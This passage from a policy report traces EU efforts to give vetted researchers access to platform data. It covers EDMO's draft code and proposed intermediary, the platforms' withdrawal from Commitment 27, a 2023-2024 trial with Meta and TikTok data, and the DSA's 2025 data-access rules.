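In every category, researchers must keep personal data to the minimum and pass the ethical and methodological reviews. In the middle two categories, they must also encrypt data they send to colleagues elsewhere and, within 90 days, destroy any personal data they collected by accident or don't need.

#### Celebrity posts and political views

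In one of EDMO's examples, a project that looks harmless can end up in the highest category. A university team asks a platform for public posts about celebrities and entertainment. People who post publicly about a film can expect strangers to read their opinions, and they would suffer little harm if those opinions leaked. Based on these posts alone, the project would probably belong in category D.

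The team, however, wants to know when users make entertainment political, and suspects the answer depends on their ideology. It has no survey of the users' views, so it plans to use a statistical model that infers each person's ideology from the accounts they follow. Someone who posts about a singer would not expect a university to label them left-wing or right-wing. If the labels leaked, people could face harassment or lose their jobs. A wrong label could do as much damage as a correct one, and under the draft both are personal data.

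The inference moves the project from the low end to the high end of both axes, so the team has to plan for category A. The team can analyse the posts and keep the labels in the platform's clean room or in an equivalent room at its own university. The university's version could be a physical room that only authorised people can enter, where the university monitors their work and the computers are encrypted and have no internet connection.

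Much of this is a matter of judgement because the draft sets no numerical threshold between low and high risk. Another reviewer might argue that people who publicly follow a dozen politicians have already revealed their views. The category also affects who holds the data. In categories B and C, researchers can normally download the data and store them on their own systems, but in category A the platform's sensitive data stay in its clean room. A company that disliked a project could therefore gain more control over it by insisting on a higher risk rating.

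### Safeguards the group turned down

The group decided not to recommend differential privacy, the technique Facebook had used for its URLs dataset, although the draft does not forbid it. Differential privacy systems often set a "privacy budget" that limits how many analyses researchers can run, which makes it hard to explore unfamiliar data. Small datasets need proportionately more noise. The group also objected that the noise changes with every new analysis, which makes studies impossible to replicate.

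The replication objection is too broad. It applies to a system that adds fresh noise each time a researcher queries the data, but Facebook added noise to its tables before releasing them, so researchers using the same version would see the same figures. A better reason to reject the technique is that noisy totals can't replace the records about individuals that the group wanted researchers to have.

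The group also rejected the HathiTrust model, in which researchers submit code without seeing the data, partly because members thought it would seriously endanger the independence and integrity of the research.

The group considered requiring universities to hold a recognised security certificate. IT specialists at universities and research organisations in Europe and the US told it that no common standard existed and that certification would often cost too much. Without such a certificate, somebody has to judge each project's security separately.

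### The missing reviewer, owner and monitor

Under the draft, the platform that holds the data makes this judgement. The group had written detailed rules to protect researchers' independence but had to leave the final review to the platform because nobody else was available. It called this arrangement a product of the status quo and strongly recommended that an independent intermediary take over the review. The intermediary might check the platform's safeguards as well as the researchers'.

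The draft is also stricter with researchers than with platforms. It requires ethical review and data minimisation from researchers in every category. Platforms must publish codebooks and provide clean rooms for high-risk work, but the draft only recommends audits of the software that prepares the data. Such audits should find faults like the one Facebook had admitted eight months earlier, when it said its dataset lacked about half of its American users.

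The code also lacked two bodies it needed to take effect. The first was an owner, the organisation responsible for the code. An industry association normally owns a GDPR code, because such a code normally covers one industry. EDMO's draft covered platforms and researchers, and no association represented both. EDMO had organised the drafting because there was no obvious owner.

The second was a monitoring body, which checks whether signatories follow the code. The GDPR requires this body to have expertise in the code's subject and accreditation from a data protection authority. Once the code had an owner and a monitoring body, one or more data protection authorities would still have to approve it. Companies and universities could therefore choose to follow the 2022 report, but doing so would not give them the legal protection that had made a GDPR code attractive.

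### What Meta and Twitter wanted

Of the three companies in the group, only Meta and Twitter attached letters to the report. Meta's main concern was legal risk. It wrote that without an independent reviewer, companies would remain unsure whether sharing data for research was legal and how much liability each side would bear. It also feared that researchers might pass data on or move it to less secure systems.

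EDMO warned in its 2023 paper on the intermediary that companies may increase their liability by examining research proposals in detail, presumably because they could then count as joint controllers. An intermediary would reduce that risk, but a company would still be liable for how it prepared and shared the data.

Meta asked for a clear division of responsibilities, a precise definition of who may apply, and approval of the draft code by data protection authorities. It also wanted the intermediary to check companies' codebooks and data pipelines, to spare researchers the "burden". The draft code assigns these checks to the researchers who use the data, and they have the strongest motive to find a fault. Meta's version would therefore be an improvement only if the intermediary had staff who could read the company's source code.

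Twitter called an intermediary "critical" but had more reservations about the draft. It wanted explicit limits on how researchers could use data, like those in its agreements with software developers. It thought the rules on specially protected data were still unclear, which mattered because much social research involves people's politics, religion or health. It also saw a conflict between keeping data for research and the deletion systems that platforms had built, often at great expense, to comply with existing law. The draft encouraged platforms to keep data on elections, wars and other major events, but researchers also need data from quiet periods for comparison.

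Twitter's remaining objection was that the definition of a researcher would admit organisations that do research to influence public opinion. Tromble defended the wording in an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*. She said the group had wanted to include as many people as the GDPR permits, but the law's special treatment covers scientific and historical research, not journalism, and its requirements for methods and institutions are hard to meet even for academics. Companies have reason to worry about campaigners who present advocacy as science, but many of their most persistent critics work for advocacy groups, so excluding these groups would also protect companies from scrutiny. An independent reviewer could examine each project's methods instead of excluding a whole type of organisation.

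### Six functions for the new body

In May 2023 EDMO set up a second working group, again under Tromble, to design the intermediary. Its sixteen members included employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but nobody from Twitter. They gave themselves six months to settle the body's functions, staffing, budget, legal form and location. Their paper on core tasks and principles, published the same year, lists six functions:

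1. **Vetting.** The body would set common standards for researchers and their proposals, carry out reviews and certify the results to platforms and regulators.
2. **Checking data.** It would review codebooks and could audit the data and the software that prepares them.
3. **Setting priorities.** It would regularly bring researchers together to advise platforms and regulators on which data to release first.
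4. **Mediation.** It would hear complaints from researchers and platforms.
5. **Running the code of conduct.** It would become the missing owner, and either monitor compliance itself or appoint others to do so.
6. **Advising regulators.** It could give Digital Services Coordinators expert opinions on applications under the DSA, but the decisions would remain theirs.

The list leaves out the 2022 report's idea for a public website where users could learn about research under the code and exercise their rights over their data.

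The intermediary could accredit universities whose own ethics and data protection reviews met its standards, and concentrate its own reviews on researchers whose institutions had no such systems. This would prevent one office from becoming a bottleneck and would help smaller universities and civil society groups. But some universities would then be vetting their own staff. A university gains prestige and grants when its researchers get rare data, so a platform might trust its certificate less than one from the intermediary. The paper does not explain how the intermediary would check universities after accrediting them.

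The six functions could also conflict. A body that had certified a researcher as trustworthy might later have to hear a platform's complaint that the same researcher had broken the rules. If it also monitored the code, it would be supervising a procedure in which it took part. The paper allows for an outside monitor, which would solve the second problem but not the first. It also proposes that the intermediary's bylaws provide from the start for independent review of the intermediary's own conduct, with sanctions where necessary.

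The group wanted trustees to serve the public at large instead of representing a region or an interest group. Platforms, researchers and others would have a say in the body's decisions, but no powerful outsider should have undue influence. The body would publish its main financial documents, and its funding arrangements would have to prevent both contributors and clients from controlling it. A body funded by fees from platforms could become as dependent on them as one funded by their donations. The paper gives no budget and does not specify who should fund the body. The group left detailed proposals on governance and finance to a later report.

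The paper counts generative AI companies among the data holders, but all six functions concern access to data. A researcher who wanted to train a company's model would need a reviewer who could judge what the altered model might do, and the paper doesn't discuss that kind of expertise.

The second group also had researchers test the procedure on data from Meta and TikTok. A permanent body needed steady funding, however, and the platforms had already promised some.

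### Commitment 27

The promise dates from 16 June 2022, about two weeks after the first EDMO report, when 34 organisations signed a stronger version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement between platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Platforms that accepted Commitment 27 agreed to develop, fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers and their proposals, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*.

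Under the commitment, platforms would work with the European Commission, civil society and data protection authorities to set up the body, taking EDMO's draft into account where appropriate. They would share the cost of developing it from 2022. Once the body existed, they would give personal data to the researchers it vetted, under procedures it would write. Until then, they would run pilot projects. They also agreed to disclose how much they paid and how many vetted projects they had helped.

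This was a stronger promise than Facebook had made to Social Science One, because several competing companies would pay and the intermediary would set the procedures. But it covered only research on disinformation, and set no minimum payment and no deadline beyond "a reasonable timeline". Signatories could also choose which commitments to accept, and could drop one later by discussing the change with the code's task force and filing a new form that explained why the commitment was no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable".

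#### The platforms withdraw

In January 2025 the signatories applied to turn the voluntary code into a formal code of conduct under the DSA. The European Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it on 13 February, effective 1 July. From then on, independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms kept their commitments under the code. Regulators would also use the code to help judge whether platforms were doing enough to limit the risks of their services.

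The platforms revised their commitments before this happened. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared their forms from 2022 and 2025. The organisation, a nonprofit that has itself signed the code, found that the average number of measures per service fell by 31%, from about 77 to 53. The average for measures that support researchers fell from 7.5 to 3.5 out of a possible 14. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all dropped Commitment 27.

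Google (2025) said that the commitment might conflict with Article 40 of the DSA, and that it expected the Commission's forthcoming detailed rules on researcher access to cover the issue. TikTok (2025) also expected an overlap with those rules. It added that the body would require a joint industry commitment, which was "non-existent at the moment", and pointed out that it had been one of only two platforms to take part in the pilot.

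The companies had some reason to wait before paying for a new body, because the coming rules might give its work to regulators. But overlap with the law was not a good reason to leave, because the signatories had already agreed that the DSA would prevail wherever it overlapped with the code. EDMO had also designed the intermediary to work under both voluntary schemes and the DSA, which allows for independent advisory mechanisms. TikTok's other argument was partly circular, because the companies were now abandoning a joint commitment the industry had made in 2022.

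The prospect of audits probably mattered too. Under the voluntary code, a platform that did little to create the intermediary risked some criticism in the press. After July 2025, an auditor would have examined what a platform that had kept Commitment 27 had done and paid since 2022. Google and TikTok both gave up that commitment, which would have let an outside body choose researchers and write the rules for sharing personal data. They kept Commitment 26, which concerns access to public and anonymised data through the companies' own tools.

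Commitment 27 is still in the code, because the signatories left the commitments unchanged when they converted it. None of the big platforms subscribes to it, so auditors have nothing to check. X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023 and was still absent when The Star's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025) reported on the 42 signatories. Meta based its report for the second half of 2025, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, on the reduced commitments it had filed in January 2025.

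## The European trial with Meta and TikTok data, 2023 to 2024

When EDMO published its draft code in 2022, nobody had tested the procedure. In October 2023, while a second working group was still designing the permanent intermediary, EDMO began a trial using data from Meta and TikTok, with a scholar acting as the intermediary. The trial was also practice for Article 40 of the DSA, for which the European Commission was only beginning to draft detailed rules. EDMO sent the Commission its findings in December 2024 as comments on the draft rules.

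### Participants

The researchers came from the University of Amsterdam and the Institut Mines-Télécom, a French group of engineering and business schools. They were to analyse the data through the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), a French centre which gives researchers remote access to sensitive records on business, finance, education and health. CASD expected three users, two in the Netherlands and one in France.

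The future Digital Services Coordinators of France, the Netherlands and Ireland took part. None of the researchers worked in Ireland, but most of the largest platforms have their EU base there, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is the one that formally demands data from them. EDMO also brought in the three countries' data protection authorities, although Article 40 doesn't require their review.

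The mock intermediary was one scholar, who recruited outside experts to review the applications and passed their verdicts to the regulators. The scholar's work covered only two of the six functions EDMO was planning for the permanent body: vetting projects and advising regulators. CASD, not the platforms, had custody of the data.

Rebekah Tromble, who had led both EDMO working groups, chaired the trial. Staff from her institute at George Washington University ran it day to day.

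### Two datasets agreed in advance

Meta supplied a new version of the URLs dataset it had built for Social Science One. The new version had pseudonymised records about individuals instead of noisy totals, so researchers could examine how users' characteristics relate to the links they see and react to, including links to sites known for hate speech or disinformation.

TikTok offered records of users reporting content that they thought broke the rules, along with what TikTok did about each report. Researchers could use these records to study which users report the most, how TikTok responds to different kinds of reports, and whether the outcome depends on who made the report.

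Both companies replaced user IDs with random codes that nobody could reverse. They gave each user's country but no finer location, and grouped ages into ten-year ranges. Neither dataset contained specially protected data, such as data on health or religion. EDMO thought the draft code would probably rate the projects as medium risk, which calls for a restricted API. It used CASD's locked environment anyway, to test whether a third party's system could replace one run by a platform.

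The most artificial part of the trial was the choice of data. Under the DSA, researchers start with a question and request the data to answer it. In the trial, EDMO had agreed with the companies beforehand on the data they would provide, and the researchers had to find questions that suited it. A company is unlikely to contest a request for data it has already offered, so the trial couldn't show how Meta or TikTok would respond to an unwelcome request.

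The researchers had other advantages that ordinary applicants may lack. They received codebooks before they applied, and the companies revised these over several rounds of questions. They knew which secure environment they would use and had its technical documentation. EDMO paid them a stipend, and their institutions had lawyers, data protection officers and technical staff who could help.

### From application to approval

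The researchers worked together on two applications. The Amsterdam team sent the request for TikTok data to the Dutch regulator, and the Institut Mines-Télécom sent the request for Meta data to the French one.

Each application began with proof that the institution was a nonprofit research organisation and that the researchers worked there. The researchers also signed statements that they had no conflicting jobs or financial interests, and no involvement with sanctioned countries or any state's defence, intelligence or police agencies.

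The longest part was a data plan modelled on the one in the draft code, including its risk rating. Further questions covered ethical issues, such as whether the findings could harm a particular community and whether the study included children or prisoners. The plan also had to name the project's funders and explain how the researchers would publish the results.

The two national regulators first checked that the applications were complete, and one had to ask for a missing document. They then passed the applications to the mock intermediary, and three reviews ran at the same time. The intermediary's experts judged data protection, ethics and scientific merit. The regulators focused on the researchers' affiliation, funding and independence from commercial interests, while the data protection authorities looked at privacy risks.

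The expert reviews were favourable, and the intermediary sent advisory letters to the regulators, with copies to the researchers. Both regulators approved the applications. One deliberately gave the letters significant weight. The other carried out more thorough reviews of its own, and an intermediary saves a regulator little work if the regulator repeats the reviews.

The applications then went to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, which conducted another review. It was then supposed to issue mock reasoned requests to the platforms but never did. EDMO blamed problems at this stage, including staff changes and bad timing at the regulator, overstretched data protection authorities, practical difficulties between the Amsterdam researchers and CASD, and the dispute over TikTok's contract.

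#### Finding and training reviewers

Fewer than half of the 15 people the scholar approached to review the applications were available, even though the scholar had contacts around the world. Those who agreed delivered their reviews on time, and there were enough of them for two applications. A permanent body would need many more reviewers, and EDMO planned to pay them.

Several reviewers struggled despite detailed written instructions. The applications were very different from the journal articles they were used to judging, and some reviewers expected long methods sections that Article 40 doesn't require. The scholar answered questions and corrected misunderstandings one by one, which would be impractical with hundreds of applications. EDMO concluded that an intermediary would need proper training materials.

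*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of researchers which suggested that Coimisiún na Meán would receive around 450 applications in its first six months. If each application needed three outside reviews and half of the experts approached agreed, somebody would have to send about 2,700 invitations.

The Commission's draft rules gave the regulator 21 days to decide on a complete application. EDMO called this unrealistic even under the best conditions and recommended 60 days. The final rules allow more than 60 days.

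### The letter that opened the Meta data

The researchers received Meta's data even though the Irish regulator never issued its mock request, because access depended on a private contract between Meta and CASD. The contract included what the two organisations called a "triggering mechanism", which allowed CASD to give the researchers access once it had a letter from the mock intermediary confirming that the outside reviews were positive.

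The letter therefore served the same function as a reasoned request under the DSA. It also meant that Meta did not have to judge the research itself, which the company had given as a reason for wanting an intermediary. This is the trial's best evidence that a company will rely on an outside reviewer's judgment when releasing sensitive data, although Meta had agreed to release this dataset before anyone applied for it.

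The researchers needed only CASD's standard agreements, some of which their universities had already signed. Meta did not ask them or their universities to sign a contract with it. The researchers preferred this, partly because they did not have to negotiate with a company far more powerful than their universities.

However, the researchers could not read the contract that governed their access, because Meta repeatedly refused to show them or EDMO its agreement with CASD. Meta and CASD described the trigger in outline, but nobody else could check for hidden terms on how the researchers could analyse the data or whether they could download their results. CASD was physically and legally separate from Meta, but the researchers had to take its independence partly on trust.

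#### Ninety days

They did learn of one condition. Meta at first wanted CASD to cut off access after 30 days, citing its consent decree with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Meta had used a similar argument with Social Science One. EDMO's negotiators knew that the FTC had publicly warned the company not to use the decree as an excuse to obstruct "good-faith research in the public interest". They objected strongly, and Meta eventually conceded that the decree did not require the 30-day limit. It extended access to 90 days but refused to extend it further.

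That was still too short for the researchers to finish even the limited work they had planned, which focused on whether the data were complete and accurate. The checks they finished suggested that some records were missing, but they could not confirm this before their access ended. EDMO did not say how many records might be missing or why.

Nobody had considered what to do if a dataset turned out to be faulty, which was a serious omission because a gap had already been found in the dataset's predecessor. Companies may supply poor data unintentionally, because EDMO found that many of the employees who prepared the datasets did not know enough about the planned research to realise when their decisions might damage it.

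### Why TikTok's data never reached the researchers

TikTok offered a longer access period of 365 days. It also deposited its data with CASD. But it insisted on a data sharing agreement directly with the researchers, and the negotiations took many rounds even though TikTok started from EDMO's model contract.

They disagreed over how to divide security duties between the researchers and CASD, and over what each party would have to do after a data breach. Another problem was what obligations researchers would have if their analysis produced specially protected data. For instance, a researcher studying reports of hateful posts might produce records that suggest users' religion or sexuality, even though TikTok had supplied no such data.

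At least one researcher was not comfortable signing, and none of the researchers got access to the data. TikTok's caution is understandable given the GDPR's rules on shared liability, and so is the researcher's, because the data would sit in a system that CASD controlled. The favourable reviews did not help either side, because an intermediary can certify that a project is sound without settling who would be liable if something went wrong.

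EDMO recommended that the regulator use its reasoned request to guide the parties on which contracts to rely on. It also wanted platforms to disclose any terms in their contracts with a data centre that might affect the research. Both measures would have addressed problems that the mock intermediary had no power to solve.

### Assessing risk before seeing the data

Participants called another problem the "chicken and egg dilemma". Researchers must assess their project's privacy risks when they apply, but the risks depend on data that they haven't seen and that may not yet exist in the form they need.

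EDMO illustrated this with users' ages. Platforms typically have both the age a user gives, which is often false, and an age an algorithm estimates from the user's behaviour, which tends to be more accurate. In the example, a researcher asks for the estimated age, given as a year of birth. Such detail makes people easier to identify, and few users know that the estimate exists. The researcher therefore proposes to analyse the data in a locked environment and accepts that this will rule out some analyses.

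The platform then replies that it only sorts people into broad age groups, such as 18 to 34. If the regulator confirms this and the researcher accepts the substitute, the risk may be low enough that the researcher no longer needs the locked environment they planned the whole study around. The opposite can also happen, for example when data that seemed harmless turn out to cover so few people that individuals stand out.

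The researchers in the trial had codebooks but still could not complete a standard data protection assessment. They didn't know how many records or people the datasets would contain, because the platforms had not prepared them yet. They also didn't know the terms on which CASD would store and delete the data. The user codes were irreversible, so the researchers could not have found a person's records if that person had asked to see or delete them. Only the platforms could find those records, and the researchers had no way to make sure they would.

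*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty from outside the trial. Researchers must specify the data they want before a platform will consider sharing any, but they don't know what the platform collects. An intermediary with access to the platform's systems could help researchers word their requests, as Social Science One's commission was meant to do. The mock intermediary did not have that access.

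EDMO's solution was to approve researchers on the best information available when they apply, and to let them revise their risk assessment and safeguards once they know what data they will receive. It also supported a proposal in the Commission's draft for platforms to publish inventories of their data. It cited the documentation for Twitter's research API as a model. Twitter had improved that documentation in response to researchers' comments before closing the API in 2023.

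### What one small trial can show

The trial covered two applications from one group of well-supported researchers, and everyone involved wanted it to succeed. Its failures are therefore more informative than its successes. If a cooperative company could not settle a contract with the researchers even after the dataset had been agreed, a reluctant company will probably be harder to deal with. The successful vetting is weaker evidence because both applications were approved, so the trial didn't test whether the intermediary would reject a poor project, or how a platform or regulator would react if it did.

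EDMO concluded that an intermediary can "help significantly streamline" vetting. This is plausible, because a single body with worldwide contacts should find experts more easily than each national regulator. But EDMO did not compare the process with vetting done without an intermediary, and it did not report how many days the reviews took. CASD had expected conclusions in the first quarter of 2024, but the report came out in December.

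EDMO was also evaluating an idea it was promoting. Claes de Vreese, who signed the report with Tromble, worked at the University of Amsterdam, one of the two institutions that applied for the data. Their report is still frank about what went wrong, and most of the faults it describes were outside the intermediary's part of the trial.

The mock intermediary handled vetting and CASD handled custody, and both jobs largely got done. The trial broke down over checking the data and settling disputes, which no independent body was assigned to do. EDMO's staff had to argue with Meta over the time limit themselves, and there was no neutral party to resolve the deadlock with TikTok. Social Science One had the same problem earlier.

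### CASD after the trial

The trial led to more work for CASD, which later agreed to host Instagram data for up to seven projects, compared with one in the EDMO trial. The data come from Instagram users who have consented to take part in a programme that Meta set up with the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit. According to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*, the company does not choose the programme's researchers or comment on their questions.

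CASD has since taken on vetting as well. In December 2025, Meta announced that CASD would independently review applications to the Meta Content Library, an archive of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta, 2025). The University of Michigan's Social Media Archive had previously reviewed the applications. CASD's *New project with Meta* lists the aims as faster processing and criteria that ensure an independent assessment.

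This arrangement gives researchers an outside reviewer, but EDMO wanted a body that served many platforms and depended on none of them. CASD reviews these applications under an arrangement with one company, Meta, which also hosts the portal where researchers apply. Meta has already replaced one reviewer and could presumably replace another.

### What became of the permanent body

There is no public sign that EDMO's permanent intermediary had been founded by late 2026. In its 2023 paper, EDMO said the working group would settle the body's structure, governance and financing over the following weeks and publish its proposals in a final report. That report does not appear to have been published.

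The plan was still in place in December 2024, when EDMO urged the Commission and the national regulators, in its report on the trial, to develop training materials with the intermediary. Within weeks, the big platforms dropped Commitment 27, their promise to help pay for such a body.

No public funding for the body has appeared either. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids of up to €2.56 million to continue EDMO's work. The European Commission's *Commission launches call for the continuation of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2025) lists priorities such as exposing disinformation campaigns and protecting elections, but does not mention researcher access to platform data or the intermediary. The announcement is only a summary, so the full contract may cover more.

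Two publications from that autumn also suggest that the body did not exist. Seiling and colleagues surveyed the organisations that help researchers use the DSA and did not list it. They found that no intermediary yet regularly checked data quality or provided secure access to data. De Vreese co-wrote the paper and would almost certainly have known if EDMO had founded the body.

A month later, Scott, Stockmann and colleagues (2025) cited EDMO's 2022 report in *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* but still called for a new international body to set ethics and privacy standards for this research. Their report drew on meetings with more than 120 experts. They estimated that the body would need $75,000 to $200,000 in funding, while shared infrastructure for storing and analysing platform data would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

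In August 2026, EDMO's *Access To Data* page still said that a working group "will" support the creation of the intermediary. The page by itself is weak evidence that the plan is still active, because it also describes the paper on the body's principles, published in 2023, as a future task. EDMO does not seem to have announced that it has dropped the plan. Its report on the trial is the last known document in which it describes the intermediary as work in progress.

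## Who does the intermediary's work under EU law and in British and US proposals

The DSA allowed for an independent intermediary. Article 40(13) required the European Commission to write detailed rules on how platforms share data with researchers, and those rules could include "independent advisory mechanisms" where necessary. EDMO had designed its permanent body with that role in mind. The Commission's rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), let a regulator consult individual experts but create no standing body. They took effect at the end of October 2025 and leave most of an intermediary's work to regulators and platforms.

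The regulation applies to data the public can't see, which researchers request under Article 40(4) of the DSA. Article 40(12) covers public data, which researchers request from the platform itself. The Commission's examples of non-public data include records of what each user saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature. The academics in Meta's 2020 election study could test only changes that Meta was willing to make. Researchers can't order a new experiment under Article 40(4) either, but they can request the results of experiments a platform has already run.

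### Vetting by regulators

Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission runs. They can send the application to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base, but the platform's regulator decides. It checks that every applicant works for a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and will publish the results free of charge. It also looks at who funds the project, whether the researchers need the data they requested and how they will protect it. It has 80 working days to send the platform a reasoned request or explain to the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.

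Under Article 14 of the regulation, the regulator may choose to consult outside experts before it issues a request or rules on a platform's objection. Each expert must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the platform or the applicants, and no interest in the outcome. The regulator files the experts' opinion in an information system that it shares with regulators in other countries.

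Regulators can therefore get the kind of advice that EDMO's intermediary would have given them, but each national regulator has to organise it and find its own reviewers. The regulation provides no money or training for reviewers, although EDMO's trial had shown how hard they are to find and train.

Platforms had promised under Commitment 27 to fund an intermediary. The experts' declaration would also be a problem for such a body, because it could hardly declare that it had no financial ties to the platform whose data were at stake. A regulator might therefore not have been able to consult it under Article 14. An intermediary that wants to advise EU regulators probably needs public or charitable money.

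### Terms of access and custody

The platform's regulator also decides how researchers get the data. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data and suggest terms of access, but the regulator doesn't have to accept those terms, and researchers can ask for data that isn't in the catalogue. In its reasoned request, the regulator sets the technical means of access, any legal conditions, and the start and end dates. Platforms can't add conditions on the use of personal data. They also can't impose storage rules or limits on standard analysis tools that may hinder the research, unless the request mentions them. The regulator publishes an overview of each request, including the terms of access.

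Under these rules, the Irish regulator, not Meta, would have decided whether 90 days was long enough for the researchers in EDMO's trial. The public could have read the main terms of access, whereas Meta kept its contract with CASD secret. TikTok would have needed the regulator's agreement to include any conditions on personal data in its contract. But the regulation doesn't divide security duties between researchers and the operator of a locked system, and how to divide them was one of the issues that delayed the TikTok negotiations.

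The regulation also weakens the argument, which Facebook made to Social Science One, that the GDPR stood in the way of individual-level research. Under Article 40(4), a platform that hands over personal data in response to a reasoned request is meeting a legal obligation, which is a valid ground for processing under the GDPR. This gives platforms much of the legal certainty that EDMO had hoped to provide through a code of conduct. Researchers still need their own legal ground for processing the data.

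A third party can have custody of the data. A regulator can require a secure processing environment, which either the platform or an outside organisation may run. The operator must document that each researcher has an individual login, sees only the data in the request and has enough computing power for the project. It must also keep access logs that are good enough for an audit.

The regulation does not stop a platform from running the environment and holding the logs itself, so researchers who want to keep a critical study private depend on the regulator to choose an outside operator. It also leaves open who would pay that operator.

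### Checking the data

Nobody is responsible for checking that the data are complete and correct. Platforms must give researchers codebooks, records of changes and descriptions of how their systems fit together. If a document might expose a serious weakness in the service, the platform can tell the regulator and offer an alternative where possible. The platform also has three working days to notify the regulator that researchers have access, but this notice doesn't confirm that they received the right data.

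The regulation has no equivalent of the data pipeline audits that EDMO had recommended. The Commission can act against a platform that fails to supply what a regulator requested, but without audits, a gap like the missing half of Facebook's American users could again go unnoticed until a researcher happened to find it.

### Mediation at the platform's request

A platform can ask the regulator to amend a reasoned request only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of its confidential information. The Commission did not want commercial concerns to lead automatically to a refusal, though they can justify stricter security.

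If the regulator rejects the objection, the platform has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can decline. If the regulator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. A dispute could therefore add 65 working days, or 13 weeks, to a process that may already have taken 16 weeks. The platform pays all the costs, but this shouldn't give it much influence, because the regulator must first verify that the mediator is impartial, and the regulator doesn't have to accept the outcome.

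Researchers can't start mediation. The regulator may invite them to join a mediation that a platform has requested, but they have no similar way to raise complaints about problems such as a rejected application or an incomplete dataset. EDMO's intermediary would have heard complaints from both researchers and platforms.

Researchers have a binding claim on the data once a reasoned request is final. Social Science One could only threaten Facebook with bad publicity. The Commission enforces researchers' access under the DSA and can fine a platform. It has already fined X while enforcing the separate duty to share public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

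### The first year of applications

By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications under Article 40(4), mostly for social media data. Topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

Regulators had still not approved any applications by mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarised her keynote on 16 September. By then the standard limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications counted in May, although regulators can extend it. Regulators approve an application by issuing a reasoned request to the platform, so if Weller was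 right, no platform had received one by that date.

The number of applications can't be the main cause of the delay, because it was much lower than expected. An earlier survey had suggested that the Irish regulator alone would get around 450 in its first six months, but all the regulators together received about a ninth of that in almost seven months. Some researchers may have found the requirements daunting, or may be waiting to see whether anyone succeeds.

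Even so, much of the work falls on Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). An intermediary could do some of the expert reviewing for the regulator but could not make its decisions.

Weller also said that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. The designation should let vetted researchers request some of OpenAI's data on ChatGPT's risks to society. But Article 40 concerns data that a company holds, and the regulation does not provide for researchers to change a company's model and study the result.

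#### A rejected application

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi described how their team, one of the first to receive a decision, was turned down. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok, through hidden influencer marketing and live streams, around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they couldn't get reliably through TikTok's research API, and for unpublished material such as reported content and the company's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules.

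They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, sent its decision on 19 February 2026. The application had failed five of the seven conditions:

- The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers.
- It had said too little about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential.
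- It had not justified its choice of data and time periods.
- It had not explained clearly enough what it would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

These applicants knew the field well. Two of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, and Goanta had co-written *The Great Data Standoff*. Their application still failed on five counts, so a less experienced team would probably do no better without help.

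#### Would an intermediary have helped?

An intermediary could easily have prevented the first failure. The researchers worked full time at their universities, but the documents they sent were not in an official language of the Irish authority. A body that handled many applications would learn of this requirement from one refusal and warn the next team. It could also supply model wording on commercial interests. But a regulator could do both with a good checklist, and the team admitted that it had applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators published much of their guidance.

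Security is a stronger argument for a shared body. The team had relied on practices that had satisfied research funders, but Weller said that applicants must adhere to ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. EDMO's first working group had not required certification, partly because of the cost. A shared data centre could meet the standards once for many universities, so that each team would not have to prove that its own computers were secure.

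An intermediary would find it harder to help researchers justify their choice of data. Researchers have to explain why they need records they have never seen, and Weller called the platforms' data catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. The intermediary could add little without inside access to the platform or experience with many earlier datasets.

Goanta and Iamnitchi thought that some findings might be too sensitive for ordinary journals, and that scholars might need new forms of peer review because outsiders couldn't examine the data. An intermediary that held the data could let a journal's reviewers repeat an analysis inside its system, though under the present rules the reviewers would presumably need approval too.

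With an intermediary, the Irish regulator would still have made the decision. The team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that Irish law governed the whole procedure and that the Dutch regulator's assessment was a non-binding opinion. An intermediary's certificate would carry no more legal weight than that opinion. Platforms can challenge a reasoned request in court, so the Irish regulator has good reason to check everything itself. An intermediary would probably save the regulator more time by improving applications than by reviewing them, since Weller said that regulators go back to researchers over several rounds before they consider approval.

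Goanta and Iamnitchi came to see the application as their universities' responsibility as much as their own. They advised researchers to involve lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. Teams from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a breach. A large university can find these people, but many smaller institutions can't. An intermediary could employ them for everyone. GESIS already advises applicants, and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin tracks the outcomes of applications, though neither has a formal role in the procedure.

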